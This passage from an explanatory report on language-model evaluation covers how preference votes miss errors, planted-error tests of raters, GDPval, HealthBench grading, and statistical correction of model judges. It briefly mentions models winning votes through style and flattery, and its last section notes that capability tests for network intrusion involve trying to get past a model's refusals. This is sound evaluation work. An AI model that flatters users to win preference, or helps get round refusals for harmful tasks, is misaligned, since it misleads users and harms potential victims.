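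A related experiment supports the second reading. Fradkin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to four instructions based on each simulated user's tastes, such as a request for tables. The resulting answers were predicted to win 68% of comparisons with the model's ordinary answers. Nearly all of the gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, and changes in accuracy contributed little. Links alone accounted for 42% of the gain, although the estimates don't distinguish working links from broken ones.

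The router depends much less on links, and its win rate would still be 64% if they counted for nothing. But most of its advantage doesn't require lower-scoring models. When the researchers let it choose among ten answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, its predicted win rate was 61%. Adding other models therefore helped by a fairly small amount, and the drop from 70 to 63 is weak evidence that the index misses something important.

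Comparing the accuracy of the chosen answers with that of Gemini's ordinary ones would help to decide between the two readings. If accuracy is the same, the router is giving people what they want without making the answers less accurate. If it is lower, whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the request. A user may benefit from a livelier birthday poem, but not from a table of wrong drug doses, even if they prefer tables.

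### How to find out which one is wrong

When a benchmark ranks model A above model B but voters prefer B, an evaluator should start with the questions on which only one model got credit, because they account for the whole gap in benchmark scores. Someone who knows the subject should read both models' answers to each of these questions and solve it without looking at the answer key.

For example, suppose model A scores 140 out of 200 and model B scores 100. Only A got credit on 60 of the questions, and only B on 20. The expert finds that on 30 of those 60, B's answer was correct but in the wrong format. On another four, the key was wrong, so A got credit for a wrong answer and B lost it for a right one. The corrected scores are 136 and 134, which removes nearly all of the benchmark's evidence against the voters. The evaluator should also check some questions that both models failed, since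 the same faults could have affected those.

This check won't reveal a leak, because a memorised answer is still correct. To detect one, the evaluator can write new versions of the questions with different numbers or facts. If A's lead disappears on the new versions, it was probably due to memorisation.

If the lead survives, A really is better at the benchmark's tasks, and the next step is to look at what voters asked. Experts should mark both answers to a random sample of the voters' prompts, without knowing which model wrote which or how people voted. They should use the answers that the voters saw, not new ones from an API. The prompts on which exactly one answer is right then show what happened:

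| When only one answer is right | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It is usually A's | Voters missed B's errors or cared more about something else |
| It is usually B's | The benchmark's ranking doesn't hold for these prompts |
| It is A's and B's about equally often | A's advantage doesn't show on these prompts, and voters chose on other grounds |

In the earlier example of models that are right on 90% and 70% of prompts, a sample of 300 would contain about 100 prompts that only one model answers correctly, and that model would be A on about 80 of them. The evaluator can find out whether voters missed B's errors or forgave them by pointing out the errors and asking for a new vote. Voters who change their minds had probably missed the errors. If few of the prompts have a right answer, the benchmark and the votes are measuring different things, and both rankings may be correct.

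## Designing evaluations that can detect the difference

An evaluator who expects votes and benchmarks to disagree can plan for it before collecting data. Probably the most useful and least expensive precaution is to include known errors in some of the answers that raters see. The share of these errors that raters catch shows how much the evaluator can learn about accuracy from their votes.

### Testing the raters with known errors

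In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested PhD-level specialists who were checking research reports written by AI agents. The reports were on questions the specialists had proposed from their own field, and each specialist checked about 40 sentences per report. A quarter of the sentences were hidden test items. Huang and colleagues made most of these by altering a real sentence to introduce the kind of mistake models make, such as citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. Making an item this way is quick, because they only have to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong.

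The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, yet they judged only 60.8% of the test items correctly. That figure combines true and false items, so it doesn't show what share of the errors they caught. About 120 of the 143 items were false, so someone who rejected every item would have scored 84%. Depending on how they did on the true items, the specialists caught somewhere between 53% and 73% of the false ones. Evaluators should therefore report errors caught and false alarms separately.

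Planted errors also have to be findable. *EduPanel* (2026) showed 12 experts an AI's ratings of teaching videos, with 26 of the scores replaced by wrong ones. It kept only errors that an expert could confirm from the video, and used 80 unaltered scores to measure false alarms.

Even a crude attention check can save money. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes one designed to be simple and visible. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed, despite screening, pilot studies and a bonus for passing. Collecting more votes from such a group would mostly give a more precise measure of how inattentive workers vote.

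To measure how often raters notice errors in side-by-side comparisons, the evaluator can show them pairs in which exactly one answer is wrong, and ask them to mark the wrong answer or say that they can't tell. If they mark the wrong answer in 45% of pairs and the correct one in 15%, they probably also guessed right in about 15%, so the detection rate is about 45 − 15 = 30%. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Each model should give the wrong answer in half of the pairs, so that a preference for one model's style cancels out.

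Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The evaluator should therefore mix in real mistakes, which are easy to collect from the models' answers to questions with known solutions.

Another check is to include two models that write alike and have a known accuracy gap. If the gap is 20 points and the more accurate model wins 53% of votes, the voting formula given earlier implies a detection rate of 30%. But even after 2,200 votes, the margin of error on that estimate is 21 points, so planted errors give a better measurement for far less work. The known pair adds a test of whether people vote on the errors they notice.

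### Scoring correctness apart from preference

Hosking and colleagues warn that a single preference score is likely to obscure factual errors. Their crowdworkers also marked extra errors in answers that were bad in other ways, so it is safer to have one group mark errors and another vote. Hosking and colleagues think precise instructions, examples and training would reduce the problem but not remove it.

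An evaluator who wants one number can then combine the two scores by a stated rule. For example, an answer with a serious error could automatically lose to one without, and votes could decide every other comparison. In the earlier example, the models were right on 90% and 70% of prompts, and the weaker one won 56% of votes when voters noticed 30% of errors and liked its style. Under this rule, the better model wins 53% of comparisons.

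The evaluator has to define "serious" before seeing any results, or they could choose a definition that favours one model. They should also report the two separate scores beside the combined one. If the weaker model won 70% of the votes on style, it would lead even under this rule, and readers who saw only the combined score wouldn't know why.

### Who should look for errors, and how often

*STORYSUMM* (2024) found large differences in how well groups of raters detect false statements in summaries of stories. Workers on Mechanical Turk found almost no errors, freelancers from Upwork found more, and experts who discussed their verdicts found the most. Even when the freelancers checked summaries line by line, they found only two-thirds of the errors that all the methods combined found.

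One careful reading often misses errors in medical answers too. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers check chatbots' answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. They also had GPT-5 look for errors, then sent 834 disputed passages to medical experts, who found errors in about 700. By the published counts, a typical first reader flagged only 17% of those errors and GPT-5 flagged 75%.

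Those percentages exaggerate the difference, since 389 of the passages were included only because GPT-5 had flagged them. The experts had also read the earlier readers' comments, which may have made them more willing to see an error. Still, human readers caught some errors that GPT-5 missed, so neither should write an answer key alone.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues reduced the specialist work needed for a second reading. A model checked each claim and presented its evidence, and the specialist looked again only where the model's verdict differed from the existing label. After three rounds, each with a stronger model, 90.9% of the labels on the test items were correct, up from 60.8%. In the first round, correct model verdicts helped the specialists correct 22.4% of the labels, while incorrect verdicts misled them on only 2.8%.

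The 90.9% figure is for labels that people and models produced together after several looks at the same items, so it doesn't show that the specialists had become better at checking alone. But all three rounds of review together took only about half as much expert time as the original labelling.

Raters also need sources and tools. In BigCodeArena, most model judges predicted people's votes better when they could see what the programs produced. Surge AI says that the experts who vote on its Antidote leaderboard check every citation, run every piece of code and may spend hours on one answer. One rater who lived near Latham, New York, found that most of the restaurants an answer recommended there didn't exist. But Surge AI doesn't report what share of errors its raters catch.

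### GDPval and comparison by professionals

In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), raters with both expertise and time make blind comparisons. The 1,320 tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. In one task, an accountant has to prepare a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

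For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared models' work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. They saw the original request and its reference files, and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

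To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts is one minus the absolute difference between their scores. Average agreement was 70.8% among professionals and 65.7% between professionals and an automated grader based on GPT-5. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

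Presentation influences even expert graders. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, and was particularly strong on the look of its documents and slides. GPT-5 was more accurate but lost mainly because of formatting errors. Formatting is part of the job for someone preparing a client's slides, so professionals are right to care about it. But the graders' written reasons were needed, along with the win rate, to show that the more accurate model had come second.

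*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used GDPval's tasks but replaced the professional judges with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which received the scoring guide for each task. Three model judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of verdicts, but this doesn't show that professionals would have agreed with any of them. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider GDPval's automated grader a full substitute for experts, and found that it agreed with experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models.

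EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval was wrong to choose its subjects by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. They were promoting a rival benchmark, but their objection matters to anyone who wants to tell the most capable models apart.

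### HealthBench and grading by written criteria

An evaluator can ask whether an answer does specific things instead of asking which answer is better. OpenAI's HealthBench does this with 5,000 health conversations and was developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each conversation has a list of criteria with positive or negative points, and that the grader marks each one as met or not met.

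In a hypothetical example, someone who takes a blood thinner asks about ibuprofen. An answer earns eight points for warning about bleeding and four for suggesting a safer painkiller, and loses eight for recommending a dangerous dose. The score is the net points divided by the 12 available. An answer that does all three things gets 4/12, or 33%, the same as a harmless answer that only suggests the safer painkiller. An evaluation should therefore report a separate count of dangerous statements beside the total score.

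Physicians often disagree even about such narrow questions. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, which is 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Their scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235 out of a maximum of 1. An evaluator therefore needs to average over many conversations to assess a model.

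Model graders agree with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another. The usual measure, macro-F1, weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, so a grader that marked everything as met would score at most 0.5. On the original English data, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians' verdicts. On a small subset of those data, *JHealthBench-L* reports 0.667 to 0.674 for its graders and 0.728 for physicians compared with one another.

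Splitting a judgement into yes-or-no questions seems to help graders. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared this approach with one based on general principles when grading health assistants, and agreement with six experts was 0.79 with the questions and 0.43 with the principles. The researchers developed the question-based method themselves, and the two methods may also have differed in other ways.

HealthBench was still in use in late 2026. *Does the Citation Matter?* applied HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, sending GPT-4.1 a separate request for each of 41,180 criteria.

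### Correcting a model judge

Evaluators should give a model judge a checked reference answer wherever one exists, whether the judge applies criteria or picks winners. Krumdick and colleagues found that doing so restored most of the judges' agreement with experts on questions the judges couldn't answer themselves. Some bias usually remains, but evaluators can use a sample of expert labels to remove it from the average.

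The standard method is prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The earlier example, in which a judge passed 80% of 10,000 answers, used its simplest form:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j)$$

Here $f$ is the judge's verdict on an answer and $y$ is the expert's, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a fail. The first term is the judge's pass rate on the $N$ = 10,000 answers that only the judge graded, and the second is the judge's average error on the $n$ = 500 answers that experts also graded. With the earlier figures, the estimate is 0.80 − (0.81 − 0.91) = 0.90.

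The 95% margin of error adds up the uncertainty in both terms:

$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

Suppose that on the 500 shared answers, the judge marked 60 correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct. The variance of its errors, $\sigma^2_{f-y}$, is then 0.13, and the variance of its verdicts, $\sigma^2_f$, is 0.16. The margin of error is 3.3 percentage points. The 500 expert labels alone would give an estimate of 91% with a margin of 2.5 points, so using the judge has made the estimate less precise.

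*PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting how much the judge counts:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

The estimate is the experts' pass rate, $\bar y$, plus $\lambda$ times the difference between the judge's pass rates on the two sets of answers. Setting $\lambda$ = 1 gives the original method, and at $\lambda$ = 0 the judge has no effect. The best $\lambda$ is higher when the judge's verdicts follow the experts' more closely, and here it is about 0.33. The estimate becomes 0.91 + 0.33 × (0.80 − 0.81), or 90.7%, with a margin of 2.2 points. The judge now reduces the number of expert labels needed by about a fifth.

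Saving a fifth of the human labels is a small benefit for the work of building a judge. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and calls a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The squared correlation in this example is 0.22. Arawjo's software also requires at least 15 human labels before it calculates anything. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can save at most half of the labels.

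Arawjo also found that significance tests on a judge's uncorrected scores can be unreliable even when agreement is high. For many measures of agreement, false positives were most common when agreement was almost perfect. This is probably because a more consistent judge produces less noise, so even a small bias in favour of one model looks significant.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested the correction on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They treated 10% of the votes as known and had GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 predict the rest. A 90% interval should contain the true win rate in 90% of trials. Intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true win rate in half of the six combinations of judge and opponent, while intervals from the tuned correction contained it close to 90% of the time in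 all six.

However, the corrected intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, whereas by the standard formula the 41 to 49 known votes alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points. The correction removed the judges' bias, but these judges predicted votes too poorly to reduce the number of human votes needed. To find out which model is right more often, an evaluator would also have to correct the judge with expert verdicts on correctness instead of votes.

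The correction requires experts to label a random sample of answers. These labels must not be used to write or tune the judge's instructions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used to correct them. When an evaluation compares two models, experts should label both models' answers to the same prompts, because the judge may score one model more harshly than the other.

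### Choosing prompts on which models differ

Two good models, A and B, give equally correct answers to most easy prompts, so votes on those prompts reveal little about accuracy. If an evaluator finds harder prompts that double both the share only A gets right and the share only B gets right, the accuracy gap also doubles. Detecting the gap then takes half as many benchmark questions, or a quarter as many votes from raters.

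The reduction in votes needed depends on raters noticing errors equally well on the harder prompts, which is doubtful. If the detection rate falls from 30% to 15%, the reduction disappears. Harder prompts therefore help most when raters have expertise, sources or reference answers.

The evaluator should choose the prompts by how much several other models disagree on them. Choosing prompts that model B has failed would be unfair to B, because some of those failures would be bad luck that wouldn't recur if B answered again. Experts should then check the answer keys of the selected prompts, because prompts with wrong keys are especially likely to be selected.

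Another approach is to use an early round of votes to find the most useful prompts. Lee analyses a two-stage design that spreads a small share of the votes across every type of prompt, then concentrates the rest on the 10% to 30% of types that separate the models best. This design helps only if a few types account for most of the difference between the models. Lee found that on Arena the difference was usually spread across many types, and proved that in such cases no way of allocating votes can do much better than following the natural mix of prompts.

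Selecting hard prompts also makes an evaluation less representative of ordinary use. If A wins 56% of votes on hard prompts and 50.5% on the rest, and hard prompts make up a fifth of what people ask, A's win rate in ordinary use is only 51.6%. The evaluator can calculate that figure only by also keeping a random sample of ordinary prompts.

### A plan for two models five points apart

Suppose model A correctly answers 80% of questions with known answers and model B 75%. Only A is right on 15% of the questions, and only B on 10%. A benchmark needs about 780 questions to detect this gap with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Detecting it from preference votes takes far more votes than that, as the table shows. The last column gives the share of style-based votes that B would need to cancel A's lead.

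| Errors noticed | A's win rate with neutral style | Decisive votes needed | B's share of style votes for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52.5% | 3,100 | 53.3% |
| 60% | 51.5% | 8,700 | 51.8% |
| 30% | 50.75% | 35,000 | 50.8% |
| 10% | 50.25% | 314,000 | 50.3% |

At a 30% detection rate, the tiniest advantage in style would hide A's lead, and style control isn't precise enough to rule one out. Votes are therefore the wrong tool for finding this gap. They can still show which model people like better, so a sensible plan measures the two things separately:

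| Part of the study | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| New benchmark questions with checked keys | 780 | Accuracy on the benchmark's tasks |
| Pairs with one known error | 200 | Detection rate, to within 10 points |
| Pairs with no error | 100 | False alarms |
| Votes on ordinary prompts | 2,400 decisive, about 3,750 in all | Preference, to within about 3 points |
| Ordinary prompts that experts mark | 410, plus 8,000 that only a judge marks | Accuracy in ordinary use |

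The benchmark supplies most of the calibration pairs. Of its 780 questions, there will be about 117 that only A gets right and 78 that only B gets right. The evaluator can take 78 of each and plant errors in 22 more answers from each model, for a total of 200 pairs. These should be hidden among the ordinary pairs so that raters don't check them with special care.

To detect a five-point gap on ordinary prompts, experts would have to mark both answers to 410 prompts if a judge is also used, or about 780 if not. The lower figure assumes that the judge's verdicts on the difference between two answers have a squared correlation of 0.5 with the experts'. At 15 minutes an answer, marking the 820 answers to those 410 prompts takes 205 hours. Prompts with no right answer don't need marking and don't count towards the 410.

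The evaluator should write down in advance what each result would justify:

| Benchmark | Votes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly ahead | A clearly preferred | Choose A, but don't assume that accuracy won it the votes |
| A clearly ahead | Within 3 points of even | A is more accurate on these tasks, and people like the two about equally |
| A clearly ahead | B clearly preferred | Use A where errors matter, and find out what people like about B |
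| No clear leader | One model clearly preferred | That model is better liked, and may be slightly more or less accurate |
| No clear leader | Within 3 points of even | Choose on price or speed if the remaining uncertainty is acceptable |

An even vote is consistent with the benchmark, because even raters who noticed every error would give A only 52.5% of the vote, which is within three points of even. The models may also differ in accuracy when the benchmark shows no clear leader. If A finishes one point ahead on 780 questions, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so A could be anywhere from 2.5 points worse to 4.5 points better.

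The detection rate matters most when voters clearly prefer B. If raters caught 90% of the known errors, they probably saw B's mistakes in ordinary use and liked its answers anyway. If they caught only 30%, they may have preferred B without noticing its mistakes. The experts' marks on ordinary prompts then show whether B makes more mistakes on those prompts. If it doesn't, a company building a general chatbot has little reason to overrule its users.

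### When preference is enough

Preference judgements alone are enough when the question is what people like, such as which of two tones is warmer, whether users want tables, or which birthday poem is funnier. They are also enough for choosing between two versions of a model that have passed the same accuracy tests, provided the change in style doesn't hide errors or make the model more likely to flatter.

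Patients' votes aren't enough to evaluate medical advice. A patient can judge whether an explanation is clear and kind, and both matter, but usually can't tell whether a dose is safe. Physicians should check the content against written criteria and sources. The evaluator should also report the worst failures, because a model with a good average score can still give a few dangerous answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that models' scores on HealthBench fall by a third when measured by worst-case performance.

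Preferences are even weaker evidence about whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as helping someone break into a computer network. If two models both refuse such a request, voters will see little difference between them, even if only one could do the work. To test for the ability, evaluators need tasks with a checkable result, suitable tools, and an attempt to get past the refusals. They also need to read the failed attempts, in case the model stopped because of a formatting problem or a time limit.

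A run of failures only puts an upper limit on the model's likely success rate. If the model fails 300 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who can try 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.
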